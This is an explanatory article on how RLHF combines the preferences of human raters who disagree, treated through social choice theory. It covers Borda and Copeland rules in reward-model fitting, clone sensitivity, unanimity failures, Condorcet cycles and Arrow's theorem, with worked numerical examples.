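# Combining the preferences of raters who disagree: consensus fine-tuning and social choice

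## Raters who disagree and ways to choose for them

Companies that build large language models pay people to judge what the models write, then train the models to produce more of what those people preferred. These raters, whom much of the literature calls annotators or labelers, often disagree. In one example from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a user asked which ways of physically disciplining a pet are acceptable. One answer rejected all physical discipline, the other listed acceptable ways, and the raters split over which was better. Training still needs a single target, so at some point the procedure has to turn conflicting judgments into one score.

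Electorates and committees also have members who disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of procedures that turn many people's preferences into one collective choice, took its modern form in the 1950s, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to language models. Other researchers train a model to read the opinions of a divided group and write a consensus statement that people who disagree can each endorse. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at DeepMind did this with small groups of people in the United Kingdom.

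### From judgments to a training target

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps, as Lambert (2025) lays them out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and they fit a second network, the reward model, which learns from these choices to give any answer a score r. Last, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for straying far from the model they started with. The reward model commonly rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption under which the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

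P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A lead of one point raises the chance of choosing the higher-scored answer to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The formula has no term for who is judging, so each answer gets the same score for every rater.

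Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT this way, with a team of 40 contractors and a reward model trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. They said that InstructGPT followed the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than "human values" in any broader sense.

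RLHF has since become one part of a longer training sequence. Lambert places it after instruction tuning and beside a newer kind of reinforcement learning, which is used for tasks whose answers a program can check. Those tasks don't require combining anyone's preferences. RLHF is still used for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and one would expect people to differ on these.

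### Two readings of a conflicting label

Suppose three raters prefer the first of two answers and two prefer the second. This can be read as measurement error, where one answer is better, each rater sees that imperfectly, and two of the five got it wrong. Pooling their labels is then a good idea. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that single labelers, choosing between summaries, agreed with the researchers' choices 72% of the time, while the most common label among three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. (If the researchers had always been right and the labelers had erred independently, three labelers would have reached 81%, so either the labelers shared some errors or the researchers made some of their own.) The researchers agreed with one another on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, and on about 95% of those they had discussed together. Some may have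 deferred to a colleague, but since they agreed so often after talking, they were probably looking for the same thing all along.

On the other reading, no rater is mistaken. The raters want different things, and pooling their votes decides whose preference wins. If 60% of a population would choose the first answer and we draw raters from it at random, a majority of five raters picks that answer about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. Hiring more raters therefore improves accuracy if the first answer is the correct one, but if the other 40% of people have different values, it reduces how often their preference wins from about 32% of cases to about 2%.

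Standard RLHF methods treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicting judgments as noisy observations of a common truth, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026). Doubts about this assumption are nearly as old as RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, acknowledges that its queries "do not have unambiguous ground truth", especially when two outputs are similar.

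Some more refined methods still treat disagreement between raters as noise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes one unobserved "true preference" behind each comparison and estimates it together with each rater's reliability, so that labels from raters who tend to match the inferred truth count for more. This is a sensible way to discount people who click at random, but it would normally also classify a rater who faithfully reports minority values every time as biased, because the inferred truth follows what most of the other raters chose.

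### How much of the disagreement is more than noise

Which reading fits is partly an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues studied it using two preference datasets whose builders had previously published only the combined labels.

For MultiPref, 189 people from the recruitment site Prolific judged about 10,000 pairs of answers, four people to a pair. They either marked a tie or chose the better answer and marked whether it was slightly or much better. For HelpSteer2, roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States judged about 12,000 pairs, three to five people to a pair, and gave each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They called a pair diverging when its raters disagreed about which answer was better, and set aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or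 only a slight preference.

By that test, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The sharpest conflicts, in which each answer had a rater who found it significantly better, made up 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The published version of HelpSteer2 treated high disagreement as noise and left those pairs out during data cleaning.

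To find out why raters disagreed, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and listed ten causes. Three team members then sorted 50 new pairs from each by cause, allowing several causes per pair, and agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa just under 0.6). Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% respectively, prompts that left the task unclear to 20% and 22%, and outright errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. Overall, the team estimates that matters such as style or an unclear prompt influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements.

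Judging by these figures, most conflicting labels are probably not mistakes, but there is much less evidence that the conflicts are about values. A rater who likes short answers and a rater who likes long ones differ in taste, and a developer can often satisfy both by letting users ask for the length they want. When raters disagree because a prompt is unclear, the model should ask a clarifying question. The disagreements closest to morality are about refusals. Safety was a cause in 16% of the MultiPref sample, and a choice between two ways of refusing was a cause in 20%. Neither appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample.

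The share of real value conflict depends heavily on what the prompts are about. Bakker and colleagues used political questions screened for reasonable disagreement, and asked each participant beforehand to rate a plain statement of one side. In their main evaluation, groups had at least one dissenter on 51% of the questions they considered. The figure was 37% on a second set of questions, from topics not covered in the model's training.

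Zhang and colleagues also examined how reward models score pairs of answers that divide raters. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. They also tested whether a small gap between the two scores could identify divided pairs. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on this test for MultiPref and 0.482 for HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is chance.

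The team then built reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. On MultiPref, the test result rose to 0.615, and the models predicted individual choices no less accurately (0.664 against 0.663). The gain is modest, and a developer who knows that people disagree about a pair of answers still faces the main difficulty of deciding what the model should write.

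Some labels may express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow from survey research the idea of a non-attitude, an answer that people give only because someone asked. They looked for raters who had judged the same or nearly the same material more than once. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. On prompts about harmful requests that the team judged equivalent in meaning, 29% of the paired ratings by the same person lay more than 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. (Their headline figure for that data set is 36%, but it also counts pairs in which one request really was the more harmful, so the lower number is the fairer one.)

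Noise from inconsistent raters does not simply cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and that dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The link between consistency and higher harm scores may be partly an artefact, since a rater who marks everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even if it is, a developer who cleans the data this way has already affected which side wins. Whether such cleaning improves the reward model is an open question, as the team acknowledges.

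A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had a similar result. Ten people repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If people contradict themselves that often, some of the apparent disagreement between people must come from the same inconsistency. To address this, Bakker and colleagues had every participant rate each statement twice. They kept the 1,028 of 1,524 training-round participants whose two sets of ratings matched well enough, and these people still disagreed with one another.

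### Profiles, rules and a shared example

A preference profile is the full list of what each rater prefers. An aggregation rule turns a profile into one collective choice or ranking. The choice of rule can change the result. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a profile of 23 voters from which three well-known voting rules produce three different rankings.

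A smaller profile has five raters and four statements on whether to lower the speed limit on roads, one of many questions that Bakker and colleagues asked their participants. The statements are proposals to leave the limits alone (A), leave them alone but enforce them strictly near schools (B), lower them only in towns (C), and lower them everywhere (D). The ratings below are invented, but they use Bakker and colleagues' scale, on which 7 means "strongly agree", 5 "somewhat agree", 4 "neutral" and 1 "strongly disagree".

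| Statement | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the majority's own view) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| B (a compromise) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| C (a compromise) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D (the minority's own view) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Raters 1 to 3 are the majority and raters 4 and 5 the minority. Later sections apply different rules to this table, and the rules pick different statements.

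Part of the reason is that the rules use different information. Ordinal information is only the order in which a rater ranks the options. The majority ranks them A, B, C, D, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Cardinal information adds how much better one option is than another. A majority rater scores B one point below A and D four points below C, but in the ordering each is a single step down.

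Cardinal ratings carry more information than rankings, but using them requires two assumptions. The steps of the scale have to be equal, so that going from 6 to 7 means as much as going from 1 to 2. The numbers also have to be comparable between people, so that a 5 from rater 1 means the same level of approval as a 5 from rater 4, even though some people give sevens freely and others almost never do. Bakker and colleagues assume, "for simplicity", that preferences are cardinal and comparable. They also repeated their main comparisons with medians, which depend less on the spacing of the scale, and reached the same conclusions.

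Much of RLHF avoids these assumptions by asking raters only for comparisons. When raters do give scores, developers often convert them into choices between pairs. Bakker and colleagues did this to train their reward model, and found that it learned better when they discarded pairs whose ratings differed by one point or less. In the table above, doing this would remove the majority's preference for A over B.

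Comparisons alone also make it hard to tell noise from disagreement. Four statements form six pairs, and since the two camps rank them in opposite orders, all six pairs split three against two. Without the raters' names, a developer sees a 60–40 split on every pair. Five people who shared the same values but each picked the better statement only 60% of the time would produce the same split on average.

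The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce this pattern. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the formula predicts that 69% prefer A to C and, after one more such step, that 77% prefer A to D. In this group both shares are 60%. The fitted scores therefore cannot match all the labels, and how they miss them effectively decides between the two camps. Halpern and colleagues find that, in an idealized case, this decision follows a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Developers do not usually think of fitting a reward model as holding a vote, but if fitting one model to conflicting labels already applies a voting rule, the question is which rule it should be.

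## Averaged preferences: what a single reward model computes

Under Borda's rule, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option the voter places below it. The option with the most points wins. If a developer pools the comparisons of many raters and fits one Bradley–Terry reward model to them, the model ranks the options in the same order as their total Borda points, given some idealizing assumptions.

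### From the loss to the Borda score

Take one prompt with a fixed set of candidate answers, and write P(y ≻ z) for the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z. The scores that make the raters' choices most probable are the ones that minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores predict the labels. For the pair y and z, with the gap d = r(y) − r(z), the Bradley–Terry loss is

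−P(y ≻ z) · log σ(d) − (1 − P(y ≻ z)) · log σ(−d)

where σ(d) is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to a lead of d. The total loss is the sum over all pairs. Suppose that raters compare every pair equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score at all, whatever it gives the others.

At the minimum, nudging any single score up or down makes no first-order difference to the loss. Raising r(y) changes the loss on the pair y and z at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. These differences must add up to zero for each answer y, so

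Σ P(y ≻ z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z))

with both sums running over every other answer z. The left side is the total of y's actual wins and the right side is the total that the scores predict. The best fit therefore gets every answer's total right, even if it gets every single pair wrong.

Adding one half to both sides, as if y had also met itself and drawn, turns the right side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the answers, including y. Because f is the same for every answer and rises with t, one answer has more wins than another exactly when its score r is higher. Dividing the left side by the number of answers gives the Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative. The reward model therefore ranks the answers by Borda score.

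If every rater prefers one answer to all the others, no finite scores minimize the loss, because it keeps falling as that answer's score rises. Adding a small penalty on large scores, (λ/2) · Σ r(y)², solves this. The penalty adds λ · r(y) to the right side, which still rises with r(y), so the ranking stays the same. The assumption about equal comparisons matters more. When a language model generates the candidates, the answers it writes most often are also the most frequent opponents, so Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score relative to the distribution the candidates come from.

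The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952. These early versions assumed that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which the pooled choices of people who disagree generally don't. The survey credits *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version closest to the modern one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result to RLHF.

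Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the theorem for hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They tested the effect of differing instructions on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which half the comparisons judge helpfulness and honesty and the other half judge harmlessness. The test used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each paired with one safe response and one harmful one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts. The figure was 3.7% with training only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% with training on both. Almost any kind of averaging would give a result between the two extremes, so the experiment isn't specific evidence for Borda. It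 does show that pooling the labels trades harmlessness off against helpfulness in cases where a developer would probably want harmlessness to decide.

### Averaging comparisons and averaging ratings

In the speed-limit example, three raters rank the statements A, B, C, D and two rank them D, C, B, A. Statement A gets three points from each majority rater and none from the minority, for a total of 9. Fitting the Bradley–Terry scores to these comparisons without a penalty gives the following.

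| Statement | Borda points | Comparisons won | Fitted score | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 60% | 0.31 | 4.6 |
| B | 8 | 53% | 0.10 | 5.2 |
| C | 7 | 47% | −0.10 | 5.0 |
| D | 6 | 40% | −0.31 | 3.4 |

The fitted scores predict that 55% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 65% prefer A to D. The true figure is 60% for all three pairs. Two of the predictions are wrong, but their average is correct, as the proof requires.

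The ratings give a different winner, with B highest on average and A third. A developer who collected ratings and fitted a model to them by least squares would get the averages in the last column, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this method recovers each option's average utility. Comparisons don't record how strongly each rater feels, so the minority's dislike of A (a rating of 1, against 4 for B) lowers A by only one place.

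The next stage of training can turn the 0.2 gap between A and B into a large difference in how often the model writes each. In the idealized optimum that Halpern and colleagues describe, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β · r(y)), where β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to write any of the four statements, and β is 10. After training, it writes A 87% of the time, B 11% of the time and D almost never. The model nearly always sides with the 60% of raters in the majority, although the other 40% disagreed with them on every pair.

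### Whether Borda favours compromise

Halpern and colleagues write that Borda ranks polarizing answers lower and tends to select a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to over an answer with narrower majority support. (Critics of the rule complain that such compromises are bland.) The speed-limit example is a counterexample, because A, the majority's own view, wins even though the minority gives it the lowest possible rating.

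A wins because the two camps rank the statements in exactly opposite orders. B gets one point less than A from each of three raters and one point more from each of the other two. The same happens at every further step towards D, so the majority's favourite would win with any number of compromises between the extremes, and even with a majority of 51%.

The claim can hold when the rankings are not mirror images. Suppose the two minority raters preferred B to C, and so ranked the statements D, B, C, A. B, the compromise, would then win with 10 points, against 9 for A, 6 for D and 5 for C. No rater's preference between A and B would have changed, and three of the five would still prefer A. B would win because moving C below B puts B two places above A on the minority's ballots instead of one.

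This also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose the minority raters truly hold the ranking in the original table, but report that they prefer B to C. They then get B, which they rate 4, instead of A, which they rate 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this well-known weakness of Borda's rule. Raters may not be able to exploit it, since a paid rater usually sees a small share of the comparisons and doesn't know how the others will vote.

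Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the rule demoting polarizing options in a simulated population choosing among options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the population valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so its average value was still its number. The scores they fitted to comparisons closely followed the Borda score rather than the average value. A hand calculation gives the contested option 0.9 a Borda score of 0.5, the same as the uncontested option 0.4, although its average value is more than twice as high. Its supporters' enthusiasm counts for little because they can only rank it above the other options, while its opponents rank it below four fifths of the set.

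So Borda favours a compromise when the minority ranks enough other options between it and the majority's favourite. Some theorists see merit in this. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem founded modern social choice theory, required that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how each person orders those two. Borda breaks this condition, as the reshuffling of C showed. Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that the condition is too strict, because it stops a voting rule from responding to how intensely people prefer one option to another. He proposes a weaker condition and shows that only the Borda count satisfies it together with several other standard requirements. The weaker condition lets the result between two candidates depend on how many others each voter places between them, as Gendler (2024) explains in *Non-Borda elections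 under relaxed IIA conditions*.

Maskin's argument works only if the number of options between A and B carries information about the voter. It plausibly does in an election with a handful of distinct candidates. In RLHF, a language model usually writes the options, so the number that fall between A and B may depend mainly on what the model happened to generate.

### Near-duplicates

Adding a fifth statement to the table, a clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B, changes the majority's order to A, B, paraphrase, C, D and the minority's to D, C, B, paraphrase, A. The Borda points are now A 12, B 13, paraphrase 8, C 9 and D 8. B has overtaken A, although no one has changed their view of the original four statements. This happens because all five raters rank B above the paraphrase, but only three rank A above it.

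Duplicating a statement doesn't always help it. If the raters could not tell B from its paraphrase and picked between them at random, A would keep its lead, 12 points to 10.5. In the variant where the minority ranks B second, B starts ahead of A, 10 points to 9. Each indistinguishable paraphrase of B then adds 3 points to A's score and 2.5 to B's, so three paraphrases put A ahead, 18 to 17.5.

Social choice theorists call such copies clones, and a rule is independent of clones if adding them leaves the outcome unchanged. Conitzer and colleagues had already warned that Borda lacks this property and that chatbot responses are often very similar. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few main ideas, each with many wordings. Exact copies are easy to remove before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

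Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn independence of clones into a requirement on reward models. Each answer is a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. If a new answer is close enough to an existing one, the two must get nearly the same score, and every other score may change only slightly. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on large scores violates this requirement.

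Their repair is to weight the answers. The weight w(y) is the fraction of the whole space that lies nearer to y than to any other candidate. An answer in a crowded region gets a small weight and an isolated one gets a large weight. The new loss is

−Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs. The earlier proof carries over, and the fitted model ranks answers by a weighted win rate, in which beating an answer counts in proportion to that answer's weight. When the candidates are spread evenly, all weights are equal and the method reduces to the standard one.

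Suppose each of the four speed-limit statements is assigned a quarter of the space, and B and its paraphrase split B's quarter equally. If raters choose between those two at random, A's weighted win rate is 0.575 and B's is 0.525, the same as before the paraphrase was added. But if all five raters prefer B to the paraphrase, as in the first version of the example, B's rate is 0.588 and it still overtakes A. The guarantee of Procaccia and colleagues doesn't cover that case because they assume that each rater's values change gradually across the space and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Under those assumptions, a choice between two nearly identical answers is nearly a coin toss. The assumptions fail when raters all notice the same small flaw and always vote on it.

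Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test in which GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With a standard reward model, descriptions about romance had the highest average score. When they added near-copies to the data, descriptions about art did. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores with and without the copies. They designed the test to show the problem, using simulated raters and unusually distinct topics, and they say it is not evidence of how common the problem is in practice.

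The method does not specify the embedding (the procedure that turns a text into a point), the measure of distance or the boundaries of the space, and the weights depend on all three. Procaccia and colleagues used a commercial text embedding and a unit cube as the space, and got similar results with other spaces. Halpern and colleagues observe that a developer no longer has to detect duplicates but now has to decide which answers count as close. This decision is not neutral, because two statements on speed limits that differ only by the word "not" may lie close together in an embedding, and the method would then treat opposite positions as near-copies. An odd answer far from all the others would have a large region and therefore a large weight.

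Sparse data is also a difficulty, because the theory assumes that raters have compared every pair of answers many times, while in practice a new answer may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as one option.

### When the reward model overrules everyone

Borda never ranks an answer below one that every rater likes less, a property called unanimity, or Pareto optimality. If everyone puts y above z, then y gets at least one more point than z from each rater. An unrestricted reward model inherits this property. Real reward models are restricted. They have to score answers that no rater has seen, so they compute every score from the same parameters, and changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others.

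In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest such model, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its fixed features and training sets only the weights. They prove that this linear model can score one answer above another that every rater prefers, even when it has complete data on everyone's preferences. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses.

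An example adapted from their proof shows how this happens. Each statement has two features, strictness and clarity. X has strictness 2 and clarity 1, Y has 1 for both, and Z has 0 for both. Three raters score a statement as its strictness plus its clarity. The other two score it as its clarity minus twice its strictness. The first three rank the statements X, Y, Z and the other two rank them Z, Y, X, so the raters split three to two on every pair.

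X and Y differ by one unit of strictness. Y and Z differ by one unit of strictness and one of clarity. Since the raters split the same way on both pairs, the best fit gives both pairs the same score gap. A weighted sum can only do that if clarity gets a weight of zero, and strictness gets 0.27. Every rater values clarity, but it never changed the result of a comparison, so the labels contain no evidence that they value it. Z′ is a version of Z that is 0.02 clearer and 0.01 less strict. All five raters prefer Z′ to Z, but the reward model scores it lower.

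Training the model on this unanimous comparison does not always correct the error. Ge and colleagues' construction includes the comparison in the training data and adds near-copies of X and Y, and the error remains if the copies are close enough. Z and Z′ are so alike that their scores can hardly differ, so the loss on that pair is almost the same whichever scores higher. The disputed pairs, which lie further apart, determine the weights.

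Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe this as a limited budget. When raters disagree about a pair, a wide gap between its scores incurs a high loss, because some of the labels always favor the lower-scored answer. Enough disagreement therefore caps the size of the weights, and the fit uses the limited weight on the kinds of difference that are common or large. They show that a cap alone is enough to produce a wrong order, using an example with one rater, three answers and a fixed limit on the weights.

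A richer model does not guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any degree in the features, or when it comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Their polynomial counterexample uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers for degree d, which is 8 for a quadratic and 112 for degree ten, so a more flexible model takes a more elaborate set of answers to break. The theorems show that no model of these kinds preserves unanimity on every dataset, but not that large reward models often fail on ordinary data. Developers also commonly train the features along with the weights, whereas the linear analysis holds the features fixed.

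Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimous preferences are rare among hundreds of raters. They have a different use in mind, in which the "voters" are a few written principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A violation would then give the higher reward to an answer that is worse on every principle. With three principles, one answer is better on all of them often enough for this to matter.

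Their remedy is to change the data and keep the loss. Under some further assumptions, a linear reward model respects unanimity if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. In the example above, this would mean adding pairs that differ only in clarity. Every rater would choose the clearer statement, so clarity would get a positive weight. Real data won't be perfectly even, but a developer can at least look for differences that seldom appear on their own in the dataset.

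### Majority votes before fitting

The analysis so far assumes the reward model is fitted to all the labels, including the minority's. Many developers instead take a majority vote on each pair and keep only the result, which replaces each P(y ≻ z) with 1 if most raters prefer y and 0 if most prefer z.

The proof of the Borda theorem works for any set of shares, including these. The fitted model still ranks answers by the sum of P(y ≻ z), but this sum now counts the opponents that y beats in a majority vote. Ranking options by that count is Copeland's rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951, so a single step of data cleaning has replaced the Borda count with a different voting rule.

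In the original speed-limit table, A beats three statements, B two, C one and D none, so Copeland and Borda give the same order. In both variants, Borda switches to B while Copeland still chooses A. With the paraphrase added, A has four majority wins and B has three. When the minority ranks B second, A still wins every two-way vote. Social choice theorists call an option that beats every other one a Condorcet winner, and Copeland's rule always selects it if there is one.

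The vote also erases the size of the disagreement. After the vote, the speed-limit group's data is identical to data from five people who all share the majority's ranking. The fitted gaps, which were around 0.2, now grow without limit unless there is a penalty on large scores, in which case the penalty determines their size.

With small panels the change is only partial. A panel of five raters drawn at random from a divided population will sometimes side with the minority, so the labels still reflect some of the disagreement. The fitted model comes close to Copeland's rule only when the panels are large or the majorities are lopsided.

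Ge and colleagues also examined training on majority-voted labels in their linear model. If the majority verdicts on all pairs form one consistent ranking that the model can express, training on those verdicts recovers the ranking. Training on the full set of labels does not guarantee this. But majority-based training can still violate unanimity, as can every linear method that uses only the direction of each majority, because such methods treat a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote the same.

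They therefore design a rule that treats unanimous pairs separately. It first discards every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then fills the places from the top down, each time choosing the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some setting of the weights could still put there. The rule satisfies both properties. The number of small optimization problems needed to compute it grows with the square of the number of answers, and it requires knowing, at least approximately, which answer the majority prefers in every pair.

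Ge and colleagues present the rule as theory and do not claim that it trains better models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm for linear reward models that also accepts incomplete preferences. On synthetic and real preference data, the algorithm's rankings violated unanimity and pairwise majority preferences less often than those of a linear Bradley–Terry model. It is not yet known how to run the algorithm efficiently on large sets of answers.

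## Majority preference

Copeland's rule looks only at who wins each two-way vote. Many people would take those votes as the standard a trained model ought to meet, since an answer that most raters prefer to every alternative has a simple democratic claim to be the one the model gives. The majority margin of option x over option y is

M(x, y) = N(x, y) − N(y, x)

where N(x, y) is the number of raters who prefer x to y. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every other option.

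In the speed-limit example, A has a margin of +1 over each of the other statements, so it is the Condorcet winner, even though raters 4 and 5 give it the lowest possible rating. All five raters somewhat agree with C, but C loses to A.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which a reward model's scores go against the majority. Three of five people rank three colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model fitted to all the labels scores red highest, although most of the group likes blue best. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a plain failure. A defender of Borda could answer that nobody puts red last, while two people put blue last.

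### Cycles

Majority voting does not always produce a winner. Suppose three raters rank three options as follows.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c |
| Middle | b | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, raters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and raters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each rater is consistent, but the group prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each by two votes to one, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option a developer picks, two of the three raters prefer the same alternative.

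No reward model can represent the cycle, because a would need a higher score than b, b a higher score than c, and c a higher score than a. All three options have 3 Borda points, so the ideal fit gives them equal scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that in practice, chance differences in training will leave one option slightly ahead.

If three raters ranked three options at random, the chance of a cycle would be 1 in 18. The chance rises with the number of options, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that it approaches certainty even with three raters. Such results depend on how one models the rankings. Real raters probably produce fewer cycles than random ones because they share many tastes and beliefs.

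Some cycles don't matter to a developer who only wants the best answer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that there must be a cycle if no option beats all the others, but the reverse does not hold. A Condorcet winner can exist while the options it beats form a cycle among themselves.

### Arrow's theorem

Cycles are the simplest sign of a more general difficulty. Consider a rule that takes a ranking of at least three options from each of a finite number of voters, at least two, and returns one ranking for the group. Arrow asked for five things:

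- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The result is a genuine ranking. It orders every pair (ties are allowed), and if x is at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z.
- If every voter prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y. This is the independence condition that Borda breaks.
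- No voter is a dictator, whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five.

The three-rater cycle explains much of why Arrow's theorem holds. Suppose the rule must also treat all raters alike and all options alike, which is a stronger condition than having no dictator. Given independence, the group's order of two options can then depend only on how many raters favour each, so the rule must resolve every 2–1 split the same way. If the larger side always wins, the cycle above produces no ranking, and if the smaller side always wins, the same cycle appears in reverse. Every 2–1 split must therefore be a tie. But suppose two raters rank the options a, b, c and the third ranks them b, c, a. Then a ties with both b and c, so b and c must also tie, even though all three raters prefer b to c. Arrow's theorem is stronger than this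 argument because it doesn't assume equal treatment.

The theorem covers reward models, since fitting scores to comparisons turns individual rankings into a collective one. An unrestricted reward model always produces a genuine ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. The paraphrases and reshuffled ballots that changed the Borda winner were examples of this. Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the decades of work since Arrow that a rule based on rankings has to weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes.

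*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a related result by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen defined a right as the power to decide alone between some pair of options. He showed that a rule that accepts every profile and respects unanimity can give such a right to at most one person. So if a developer lets several users decide personal matters for themselves, some combinations of preferences will produce an outcome that everyone ranks below another option.

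None of this rules out training a model fairly on the judgments of people who disagree. Arrow showed that every rule fails on some profile, but not how often it fails or how much the failure matters. Two rules that both violate independence can still differ greatly in quality. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for rules that only pick a winner, so it does not help much that a chatbot needs one good answer rather than a full ranking.

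Some procedures avoid the theorem because they don't meet its assumptions. Ordering options by their average rating gives a ranking without cycles, respects unanimity, and orders any two options independently of the others, as long as ratings are comparable between people and raters don't change them when the set of options changes.

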